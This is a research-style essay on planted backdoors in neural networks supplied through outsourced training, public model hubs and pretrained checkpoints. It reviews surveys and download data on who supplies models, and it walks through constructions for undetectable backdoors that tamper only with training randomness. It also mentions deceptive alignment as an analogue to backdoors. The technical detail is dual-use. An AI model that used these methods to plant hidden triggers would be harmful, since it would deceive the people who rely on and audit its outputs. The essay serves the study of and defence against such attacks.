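# Outsourced training, public model hubs and pretrained checkpoints as settings for planted attacks

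## The claim that defenders train honestly, and the points where others have control

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which a computer finds by working through many examples in a process called training. Whoever runs the training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. Security researchers have built backdoors in experiments since at least 2017, and since 2022 cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network no practical test can tell a backdoored copy from a clean one.

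All of these attacks require someone to plant them, so they seem to be less of a threat to an organisation that trains its own networks honestly. How much this reduces the threat in practice depends on who makes the networks people use, and which parts of the work those makers leave to others.

### A network that reads digits

Suppose a post office wants a network to read handwritten digits. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used this task for its first backdoor experiments. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. A small network might pass this list through one intermediate layer of 100 units and then to ten output units, one for each digit. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function φ. In symbols, layer i computes aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁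 + bᵢ). The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Counting the constants, this network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, and people loosely call all of them weights. The designer fixes the architecture before training, which means choosing the number of layers, their sizes and φ.

Training starts from random weights. The computer takes some labelled images, measures how far the network's scores are from the right labels, adjusts every weight to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next images. Random numbers set the starting weights and the order of the images, and in some designs they also fill a layer that then stays frozen. Together, these random numbers are the training randomness. After training, the post office tests the network on images it held back from training, and the share that the network reads correctly is its clean accuracy.

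The finished weights go into a file called a checkpoint. Anyone with the file can load and run the network, or train it further for another task, such as recognizing handwritten letters. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less training than starting over because the early layers already respond to edges and strokes. Gu and colleagues describe users who adjust all the received weights a little, and others who replace and retrain only the last few layers.

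A dishonest contractor can plant a backdoor during training. Gu and colleagues did this by adding images to the training set, each with a trigger (a small mark such as an "x" in the corner) and a label they chose. The resulting network read ordinary digits with high accuracy but misread those with the trigger. In their set-up, the customer sends the contractor an architecture, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on held-back images reaches a target. That check misses the backdoor because none of the held-back images has the trigger. The contractor cares about the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that give the output he wanted.

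### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An attacker can also cause mistakes in an honestly trained digit reader. Slight changes to a 7 in the right places may make the network read it as a 1. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and Gu and colleagues describe the phenomenon as "bugs in non-malicious models". *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Choi and Wu (2026), gives a geometric reason to expect it. If inputs are strings of n independent random bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, then almost every string is within roughly √n bit-flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. This makes adversarial examples plausible but doesn't prove that a given digit reader has them, because the argument doesn't cover every input and the pixels of a real image are not independent.

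Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, list four ways in which their backdoors differ from naturally occurring adversarial examples. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even where honest training would produce a network with no adversarial examples. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone can search for natural adversarial examples. The trainer can plant it through the randomness used in training, even if the customer verifies that every training step ran as prescribed. The backdoor also requires a far smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, that change grows like d^ε, where ε is a small positive constant, while the change for natural adversarial examples grows like √d.

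Data poisoning and backdoors are harder to separate, because poisoning the training data is one way to put a backdoor into a network. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, classifies backdoors as a form of poisoning, while Choi and Wu use "data poisoning" only for tampering that lowers overall accuracy. *NNoculation* (2020) draws the distinction that is useful for the question of honest training. It uses "data poisoning" when the user trains the model on a set that contains some bad images, and "backdooring" when the attacker runs the training and the user has only the resulting model and a few clean images to check it with.

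Someone who trains their own models honestly can therefore still end up with a backdoor. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) trained a model to read digits in the ordinary way, on data that included poisoned contributions. It read 99.03% of clean digits correctly, but only 9.81% of those containing the trigger. However, Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up its traces.

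Load-time malware is a separate threat from backdoors in a model's weights. Some checkpoint formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, so a dishonest supplier can hide ordinary malicious code that runs as soon as the recipient opens the file, even if the weights are sound. Theorems about undetectable backdoors don't apply to this code. It is relevant here because it reaches the recipient the same way a backdoored checkpoint does, in a file made by a stranger.

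### The claim at its strongest

The theorems assume a malicious trainer. In Goldwasser and colleagues' running example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier, and the firm keeps a key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves the loan. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability and also assumes an "adversarial model trainer".

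In the formal version, the honest training procedure, Train, returns a network, while a second procedure, Backdoor, returns a network and a key. The theorem is that no efficient test can distinguish Backdoor's networks from Train's. If a defender runs Train, nobody holds a key to the resulting network, because none was made.

If no efficient test separates the two kinds of network, then inspecting a network does not change the odds that it came from Backdoor. Those odds have to come from the network's history. They are close to zero for a defender who ran honest code on her own machine, with her own data and her own random numbers, and the theorem is no reason to raise them. For the bank, they depend on how far it trusts the firm.

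Dawson and colleagues come closest to arguing this outright, although they criticize the usual threat model in backdoor research (the assumptions about what attacker and defender can do), not the theorems. They call it "unreasonable to assume" that an attacker controls the training, and write that such access would be a catastrophic failure of operational security. They also consider a malicious training provider unrealistic, because outsourced training is "rare in practice" and a provider that planted an attack would ruin its reputation. They would rather study an attacker who contributes some images to a shared database.

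A break-in would be catastrophic, but that does not make it rare, and Dawson and colleagues give no figures for how often people outsource training. The appeal to reputation is better, but it works only if customers find out about the backdoor. By definition, the customer's tests will not reveal an undetectable backdoor, though a leak or a careless use of the trigger might. Concern for reputation also deters a large cloud company far more than an anonymous account. The argument covers outsourcing and break-ins but leaves out a third way to lose control that Gu and colleagues had already described, in which the user downloads a finished network from a public repository and adapts it.

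Other papers include the assumption in their threat models without arguing for it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the defender "full control over the training process" and lets the attacker tamper only with a third-party dataset. *DLP* (2024) divides control in the same way and calls this consistent with a typical deep learning scenario. In *TOP* (2021), by contrast, the defender has only the finished network and a small validation set, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) covers both kinds of defender. Dawson and colleagues reject the threat model that they themselves describe as the most common. A threat model defines the problem that a paper sets out to solve, so counting threat models would only show which problems researchers like to work on, not what happens in practice.

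### A point of logic and a point of fact

The claim conflates the logical point that a theorem about planted weaknesses does not show that honest training produces them with the empirical claim that defenders control their training.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers what happens when there is no attacker. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. Such a system would resemble a backdoored one, except that ordinary training would have produced it. ARC has its own impossibility result for backdoor detection, but considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the construction behind that result. It adds that a trained network can still be obscure in a looser sense, and that most already are to the people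 who try to understand them. An honest trainer also has an advantage over a bank that outsources its training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) points out that she has access to the whole training process, including the dataset, which may be enough to find the trigger.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) challenge the logical reading more strongly in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. A network that tells classes apart must contain internal directions that separate them. In the digit reader, some direction among the 100 numbers of the intermediate layer would lead from "7" towards "1". Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained network has such directions that can serve as backdoors, so an attacker need only identify them. If that were the whole attack, honest training would produce backdoors, and it would be harder to distinguish planted weaknesses from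 natural ones.

However, their attack also requires someone with access to the weights to change them after training. The attacker multiplies the weights of one layer by a matrix that amplifies the chosen direction, then folds the result into the output layer. An unaltered network contains the direction without the amplification, which looks more like a weakness that adversarial examples could exploit than a backdoor that someone controls, so the logical reading still holds.

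Third-party practices matter for the empirical reading of the claim. If every network in use came from a stranger's server, it would still be true that honest training plants no keys, but that would help nobody, because nobody would be relying on their own honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the risk of a backdoor applies whenever someone uses a classifier that an untrusted party trained. How often that condition holds is an empirical question that a theorem can't answer.

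### Who controls what

An attacker may control all of training or only part of it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) bases its threat model mainly on how much control the attacker has; in the extreme case, the attacker is the trainer, and the user can act only once the model is finished. Choi and Wu list four things that a backdoor attacker may alter: the training data, the randomness, the training algorithm and the model itself. Duddu and colleagues divide the pipeline by role. Different parties supply the data, the code libraries, and the architecture or pretrained model, while others train the model, own it and run it as a service. Any of these parties may be malicious.

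Applying these lists to five common arrangements gives roughly the division of control below. The recipient is the party that will use the network, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger checkpoint.

| Setting | Data | Randomness | Weights | Fine-tuning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented hardware | Recipient | Recipient's program, on the host's machine | Recipient, unless the host or an intruder interferes | Recipient | Recipient, often on top of the host's software |
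| Managed training service | Recipient sends it, supplier can alter it | Supplier | Supplier, until delivery | Supplier, or recipient after delivery | Supplier, though the recipient may specify the architecture |
| Downloaded checkpoint | Supplier for the original training, recipient for any fine-tuning | Supplier for the original training | Supplier at first, then the recipient who fine-tunes | Recipient | Recipient or supplier |
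| Community fine-tune or adapter | Original supplier, then the fine-tuner | Original supplier, then the fine-tuner | Original supplier and fine-tuner | Fine-tuner | Recipient, original supplier or fine-tuner |
| Borrowed architecture code | Recipient | Recipient, unless the borrowed code draws the numbers | Recipient | Recipient | Author of the borrowed code |

Rented hardware is the weakest case against the empirical reading. *TOP* counts cloud computers and malware-infected machines as untrusted environments alongside third-party trainers, which is fair in principle. But the host would have to interfere with a computation that the customer wrote and started, which takes much more than running a dishonest training job of its own. The software may be more vulnerable. Gu and colleagues mention an Amazon virtual machine with several deep learning frameworks preinstalled, and a customer who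 uses it runs code that the host chose.

The bank example describes a managed service. A customer might insist that the supplier use her own data and a standard algorithm, and even demand proof that it did. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of network, these safeguards do not rule out a planted attack if the supplier still draws the random numbers.

When someone fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint, two parties have trained the resulting model. Suppose the post office fine-tunes the contractor's digit reader to read letters. Its training is honest, but it starts from the contractor's weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* lists this recipient, who receives parameters and fine-tunes them, as a separate scenario. A defender in that position can truthfully say that she trains her own models. Whether this protects her depends on how much of a backdoor survives the fine-tuning,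 which only experiments can determine. With a community fine-tune, another unknown party has also trained the model, and the recipient may do no training at all.

A recipient who borrows architecture code can train every weight from scratch, on her own data and machine, and so literally satisfy the claim that defenders train honestly. Gu and colleagues describe how to build a backdoor into the digit reader by adding a second, smaller network that looks only for the mark and overrides the answer when it finds it. They don't pursue the idea because, in their scenario, the customer chooses the architecture and the contractor may not change it. That restriction doesn't protect a customer who copies the architecture from someone else, since the copied code could already include the second network. As Duddu and colleagues note of code and model providers, the person who wrote the code may never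 have access to her training data.

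## Surveys and usage data on who supplies the model

The most direct evidence on how often people build on someone else's model is a 2023 survey of practitioners. More recent studies count downloads and mentions in public code, which are less direct measures of the models people run.

### What practitioners reported in 2023

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out whether the attacks that researchers study match the way companies use AI. They recruited participants between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups for machine-learning engineers, and excluded people who said they only used products such as ChatGPT. Participants were anonymous and unpaid. The total includes 70 people who left some questions blank,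 so skipped questions lower the share for every answer to them.

Each participant answered for a single project. Of the participants, 48.1% said they fine-tuned a third-party model and 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The rest used such models unchanged, used them only during development, or did not answer. Grosse and colleagues do not give the breakdown for these groups.

Participants also reported that outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases and could not in 71.6%. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data must also be able to send the finished model an input with the trigger. Only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders both kinds of access.

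A defender can cite the 4.7% as evidence that outsiders rarely get near the training, but an attacker who supplies the starting model does not need to touch the recipient's data, as Grosse and colleagues note. If the 71.6% who kept their data closed and the 48.1% who fine-tuned a third-party model are percentages of the same base, at least 19.7% did both. These participants could truthfully say that nobody else had access to their training data, even though someone else had produced their starting weights.

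In this sample, direct access to the data was much rarer than reliance on another party's model. This is awkward for Dawson and colleagues, who would rather study an attacker who contributes data than one who controls training. But an outsider can also alter public data before a company collects it, and about 17% of participants with closed training data had taken more than half of it from public sources.

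The 24.3% who reported using no third-party models may include some who did not train their own. The question defined third-party models as "models not trained on your own data", so a bank that sent its loan records to an outside firm and got back a classifier trained only on those records could correctly answer that it used none. Goldwasser and colleagues describe customers in this position. Many of the 24.3% probably also used other people's code, since 88.8% of all participants developed their models with some open-source code. That figure includes ordinary software libraries, so it does not measure how many people copied a network's architecture.

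Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about six percentage points, but that assumes a random sample. Their respondents were English-speaking volunteers, mostly at companies based in Europe or North America. Within this sample, they found no significant link between using pretrained models and company size, experience with AI or knowledge of AI security. So there is no sign that only beginners rely on other people's models, although the researchers could have missed a weak link because they used a strict significance threshold for their 56 comparisons.

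The survey also dates from 2023, more than three years ago, so it can't show whether companies now rely more on outside models or whether they have replaced checkpoints they fine-tuned themselves with models they use over the internet.

### How people choose and check a checkpoint

Grosse and colleagues did not ask who supplied the third-party models. This is a serious gap, because fine-tuning Google's official release is much less risky than fine-tuning a stranger's upload.

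Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 users of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, about how they chose models. Most fine-tuned an existing checkpoint, commonly one released by a company such as Google or Meta. Almost all considered a model's popularity important, partly as a sign that other users trusted it. Three said they reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.

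The users then downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them and compared their performance on the task. This is much the same check as in Gu and colleagues' scenario, and it misses a backdoor for the same reason.

Ten of the 12 participants complained about missing information and nine about models that did not perform as claimed, but only three raised security or privacy risks. They preferred big companies largely for quality too, saying that these companies cleaned their datasets carefully and that their models were easy to fine-tune. This preference still gives some protection against a malicious stranger, as long as the account really belongs to the company. At the time, only 199 of the 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face had verified their identity with the site.

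Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. Jiang and colleagues also approached the users who had uploaded the most models, and those who took part had each contributed between 4 and 2,500. Someone downloading a checkpoint for the first time may check less than these users do.

### Downloads from companies, communities and strangers

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure whose models people download. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, which fits the preference for big companies in the interviews.

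The mix of suppliers had changed by 2025. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, users with no affiliation supplied 33.8% of downloads, international or online organisations 23.8%, Chinese developers 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. The largest single supplier was lmstudio-community, an online community account, with 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese company DeepSeek with 9.6%.

These figures make it hard to assume that a downloaded checkpoint comes straight from a known laboratory. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who fine-tune well-known models, repackage them or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. A recipient may think of such a copy as the laboratory's model, even though the intermediary could have changed any of its weights. Unaffiliated suppliers are not necessarily untrustworthy, and some are volunteers with a long public record.

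It has also become harder for recipients to repeat the training themselves instead of relying on the supplier. Models whose developers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. Without the data, a recipient cannot reproduce the original training run even if she can afford the computing power.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. For example, the software tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically download a small model called OPT-125M. Longpre and colleagues reduce such distortions by counting at most one download per user per day and only downloads within a year of a model's creation, though the second rule also discards real use of older models. Even a genuine download may end up in a product with a million users or never be used. The survey's 48.1% describes practitioners' projects and the 33.8% here describes downloads,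 so multiplying them to get about 16% does not give the share of companies that fine-tune models from unaffiliated users.

### Flagged models in public code

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar began with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They searched for the models' names on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. In total, 5,040 projects mentioned at least one of the models.

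Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 further models, 43 of which were also flagged. In addition, 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face mentioned a flagged model. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 of these applications, and 24 fine-tuned models were based on it. A single supplier can therefore reach many recipients, some of whom may never have heard of the original model.

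This is good evidence that developers build on files that a scanner has flagged, but weak evidence about backdoors. A flag can concern load-time malware, unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, or a backdoor in the architecture. It doesn't prove that the supplier meant harm, since Hugging Face itself uses the most-mentioned flagged model for automatic tests. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at the code that used 289 of the models, none of which was flagged for a backdoor. Their scanner data also leaves out threats such as poisoned training data, so the study doesn't estimate how many people use a model with a backdoor in its weights.

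Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring code patterns from 817 projects. None of the patterns included a step that verified where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. This method would miss any checks that developers made by hand before writing the code.

The 22.1% is the share of unsafe models that appear in at least one project, not the share of projects that use an unsafe model. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare it with the rate for models without a flag, so it remains unclear whether the warnings deter anyone. Their counts could be too high because a model mentioned in code may never have been run, or too low because they could not search private code and missed programs that assemble a model's name while running.

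### Managed training

A customer of a managed training or fine-tuning service is much like the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, because she uploads her data and the provider runs the training. Any count of such customers would have to exclude people who only rent hardware and run their own code.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe how outsourced training became popular through fine-tuning services, models available online, and tools that automatically build a model for a customer's dataset. They write that outsourcing accelerated after 2022, as companies began to adapt general-purpose models instead of training their own. They do not say how many companies use managed services.

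Grosse and colleagues asked participants whether they trained on their own servers, on cloud servers or on a mixture, but they report no results for this question. The answers would not have shown how many participants outsourced training anyway, because "cloud-provided servers" could mean either a rented machine or a managed service. The survey is therefore not evidence for or against Dawson and colleagues' view that outsourced training is rare. The 48.1% who fine-tuned third-party models could have done so on their own machines, so that figure does not show how common outsourcing is either.

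Some managed services also keep the finished model and let the customer only send it inputs and receive outputs. Because the customer can't inspect the weights, a dishonest provider would only have to hide a backdoor from someone who can query the model, which is easier than hiding it from someone who can also examine the weights.

### Whether suppliers have a reason to attack

A company that relies on a large cloud provider or a famous laboratory can reasonably argue that its supplier has no motive to harm it. The supplier depends on its customers' trust, and paying customers usually have contracts they can enforce in court. Grosse, Jiang, Nguyen and their colleagues report no case of a major provider planting a backdoor in its own model.

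Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Grosse and colleagues say that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. A backdoor is therefore worth planting only if the supplier's gain is greater than its loss from exposure multiplied by the probability that someone discovers the backdoor and traces it to the supplier. Suppose that exposure would cost a cloud provider $10 billion in lost business and damages. Even a 1% chance of exposure would then mean an expected loss of $100 million, probably more than the provider could gain by cheating one bank on its loans.

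An undetectable backdoor lowers p, and a long supply chain lowers it further. Hopkins and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model makes it hard to separate the effects of different contributions, and harder to assign responsibility. If the bank discovers a backdoor in a model that began as one company's checkpoint, passed through an intermediary and ended up at a fine-tuning service, it may be unable to prove which of them planted it. A contract with the last supplier may not help much if the first supplier planted it.

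The calculation also treats the supplier as a single person. A dishonest employee could take the whole gain and leave the company with almost all of the loss, and an intruder has even less reason to care about the company's reputation. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack of this general kind on the software for YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, in which the altered code mined cryptocurrency. The code was ordinary malware, not a backdoor in a model's weights, but it reached users through a supplier they had good reason to trust.

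L is close to zero for an anonymous account on a model hub, because the person who downloads a free checkpoint usually has no contract to enforce and an exposed uploader can open another account. Even a high chance of discovery would do little to deter such an uploader.

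## Proofs in which only the training randomness is tampered with

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a dishonest supplier can get an altered network past a customer's checks even if he uses her data and follows the training algorithm she chose. He only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues published two such constructions in 2022, and Bogdanov and colleagues added a third in July 2026. All three concern networks with a layer of random weights that training never changes, so their practical importance depends partly on how common such networks are.

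### What the bank's supplier has to achieve

In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the bank's classifier receives an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The dishonest firm could sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants what tiny change to make, for example to the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

The formal definition pairs the Backdoor procedure, which returns a classifier h and a key, with a second algorithm called Activate. Activate takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ such that

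‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x).

Here +1 means approval, −1 means refusal, ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and γ is the largest change allowed. The key therefore reverses the classifier's decision with a small change to the input.

The backdoor must also be hard to find. Consider a test that takes the complete description of a network, including every weight, and outputs "backdoored" or "honest". The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient test outputs "backdoored" almost equally often for networks from Backdoor and networks from Train. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. "Almost equally often" means that, for every positive integer k, the difference between the two rates is below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

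This definition guarantees that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. It doesn't specify how large n has to be before detection becomes impractical for the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume the input contains more numbers, or at least more bits, than the security parameter, which sets how hard the secret is to find. The five-field loan form illustrates what a customer could lose, but a real attack of this kind would need a much longer input.

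### Cosine features with a hidden direction

Goldwasser and colleagues' main white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. For an input x of d numbers, the honest algorithm works as follows:

1. For each hidden unit i, draw a list gᵢ of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and a random shift bᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each input value by the matching number in gᵢ and add up the results. This sum is written gᵢ·x, and the unit's output is cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).
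3. Keep the random numbers fixed and train only the output weights wᵢ, with any efficient method for linear classifiers.
4. Approve the application if Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) is positive, and refuse it if the sum is negative.

The dishonest firm changes only the draw of gᵢ. It picks a secret list s of d numbers, most of them zero. It then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. After that, it follows the algorithm honestly on the bank's data.

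To use the backdoor, the firm adds s to an application. This raises each gᵢ·x by gᵢ·s, which is approximately a whole number plus one half, so the cosine changes sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the unit's output is about 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, the new value is 3.6 and the output is about −0.81. Every unit changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. Because gᵢ·s is not exactly a half-integer, an application very close to the borderline might not flip. The theorem therefore assumes that the trained classifier leaves a small margin around zero.

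The firm can make the key s quite sparse. For an input of 10,000 numbers, the construction permits a key that changes only 100 of them and has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 20. If the firm sampled gᵢ honestly, gᵢ·s would follow a smooth bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The firm's values instead lie in thin layers one unit apart, with dozens of layers under the same bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

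Anyone who knows s can see the layers by computing gᵢ·s for a few units. Without s, an inspector has to find the right direction in 10,000 dimensions, and projecting onto a slightly wrong one blurs the layers into an ordinary bell curve. Searching for a direction with unusual variance doesn't help, because the variance along s is almost the same as in an honestly trained network.

The proof shows that any successful detector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Suppose someone has a test that recognizes backdoored networks, and is given a collection of random lists that are either all honest or all layered. They can use these lists as the gᵢ, complete the training, and run the test on the resulting network to find out which kind they were given. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that telling such lists apart is at least as hard as certain lattice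 problems.

A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. In two dimensions, the shortest step between grid points is easy to find, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient way to find even a roughly shortest one. New encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same difficulty. The undetectability therefore depends on this problem being hard, but an efficient detector would also threaten much of modern cryptography.

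The bank would not find the backdoor by inspecting the random numbers afterwards, but could prevent it by supplying them itself. Training the output weights with methods designed to resist adversarial examples doesn't prevent it. The attacker doesn't have to be the firm, since anyone who controls the software that draws the gᵢ could make the same substitution on an honest trainer's machine.

The key, s, is easy to steal, however. An applicant who pays for profile-cleaning once has both the original form and the altered one, and the difference between them is s, so she could then sell the service herself. Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction, which uses digital signatures, avoids this problem but does not have the same white-box guarantee.

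### The random ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network whose hidden units compute ReLU(gᵢ·x), which is gᵢ·x when positive and zero otherwise. The network compares the average of these outputs with a threshold. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a distribution that varies equally in all directions. The dishonest trainer uses one that varies slightly more along a secret sparse unit vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to an input spreads out the values gᵢ·x, which raises the average above the threshold.

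Here detection would require solving the sparse principal component problem, which means determining whether a set of random vectors has extra variance in some hidden sparse direction. This problem is presumed to be hard because of the planted clique conjecture, which states that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a small group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

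This version shows that the method doesn't depend on cosines, but the key gives its owner little advantage. According to the formula in the proof, lengthening the input raises the average output, with or without the key. Someone without the key can usually get the same effect with a change about √(1 + θ) times as long, where θ is the extra variance in the secret direction and is only a constant. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as a demonstration and say they did not try to optimize it.

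### Whether the key gives any advantage

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a similar objection to the cosine construction. They say that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but do not include a proof.

A rough calculation makes the objection plausible. If someone changes an input by an arbitrary vector of length 1, each gᵢ·x shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Since the cosine repeats every time gᵢ·x rises by 1, this scrambles the outputs of all the hidden units. The network's decision then becomes close to arbitrary, and after a few attempts an outsider would probably find a change that reverses it. The key in the example above is longer than such a change, with a length of 20.

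This conflicts with Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that their backdoor needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples. That comparison uses the √d distance for classifiers in general, but a particular kind of network may have much closer adversarial examples.

If the objection is right, it also applies to honestly trained networks of this kind. An efficient attack that works on the backdoored network without the key must work about as often on an honest one, because otherwise running the attack would tell them apart. If a bank trained such a classifier itself, anyone with the weights could then manipulate it in a similar way. The 2022 theorem would still prove that a supplier can tamper undetectably, but it would be much weaker evidence that tampering gives him a power he would otherwise lack, because he keeps a copy of the network and can search it for ordinary adversarial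 examples.

The key would still be convenient, because the firm can add it to any application without querying the network. But a convincing theorem about planted attacks should also show that other people can't do the same by searching the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues designed their construction to meet this requirement.

### A first layer that cancels a secret vector

The first layer of each network multiplies a list x of n whole numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns. Because m is smaller than n, this compresses the input. An honest trainer draws every entry of A from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and never changes it. The remaining layers can train normally, provided they don't stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. Their distortion, β, is the ratio of the most to the least they can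 stretch a difference.

The dishonest trainer first chooses a secret vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In an honest matrix, the inner product of a row with z is typically about √n in size. The trainer instead draws each row at random on the condition that this inner product is at most κ√n in size, where κ is a very small number. He can do this efficiently by choosing the small inner product first and then drawing a random row that produces it. After drawing the matrix, he carries out the rest of the training honestly.

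Since Az is nearly zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost equal to Ax. The network therefore gives almost the same output for x + z as for x, even though every input value has changed. Such pairs are called invariance-based adversarial examples, or collisions. The key lets its holder alter an input considerably with almost no effect on the output, which could help someone deceive a system that compares images or documents. This is the reverse of what the firm wanted in the bank example, since the key can't turn a refusal into an approval.

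Honest networks of this kind already contain strong collisions, so the dishonest trainer does not really introduce a new weakness. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, and a given choice satisfies the condition for one honest row with a probability of roughly κ, and for all m rows with a probability of roughly κᵐ. An honest matrix should therefore have about 2ⁿκᵐ suitable vectors, which is at least one when κ is about 2^(−n/m) or larger. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody can find these collisions efficiently in an honest network, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing one in the network it trained.

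This supports the claim that honest training protects the defender, because she needs to prevent anyone else from knowing z. It also allows a benign use. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a company could establish ownership of a network by later revealing z to prove that it had trained the network.

### How well the vector is hidden and how much it is worth

The theorem measures detectability by total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the probability that a test flags a backdoored network and the probability that it flags an honest one. It is 0 if the two kinds of network are statistically identical and 1 if some test can always separate them. Unlike the definition from 2022, it allows tests that take any amount of time, and the bound on it doesn't rely on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

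Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance is at most √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. The distance arises because the trainer's method favours matrices with more suitable vectors. If one matrix has twice as many as another, its probability relative to an honest draw is twice as high. The main part of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n.

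A distance of √(m/n) shrinks much more slowly than the difference in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition. Summing the squares of all the entries of A is a simple test that comes close to the limit. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one, because the condition on z removes almost all of each row's variation in one direction.

The value of the key is the backdoor strength. To calculate it, take the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker can achieve between two distinct inputs when he has the weights but not the key. Then divide this by the largest difference that remains when the key holder adds z to an input. A strength of 1 or less would mean that the key is no better than a search of the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least about

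2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

again apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This bound does require the assumptions about lattice problems. Both results improve as m/n falls, so a first layer that compresses its input heavily suits the attacker best.

### The theorem at the size of the demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar items, instead of classifying it by type of clothing. They chose this task because a network that ends in ten scores usually has to compress its data in a later layer, and such a layer can erase differences completely, which the theorem doesn't allow. The same restriction also excludes the ordinary digit reader with ten outputs and the bank's yes-or-no classifier.

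A simple classifier using the embeddings identified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To make the attack more visible, the researchers reduced the images' contrast, so that no pixel would go out of range, and then added a multiple of z. This adjustment lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed its embedding much less than replacing it with a picture of a different ankle boot.

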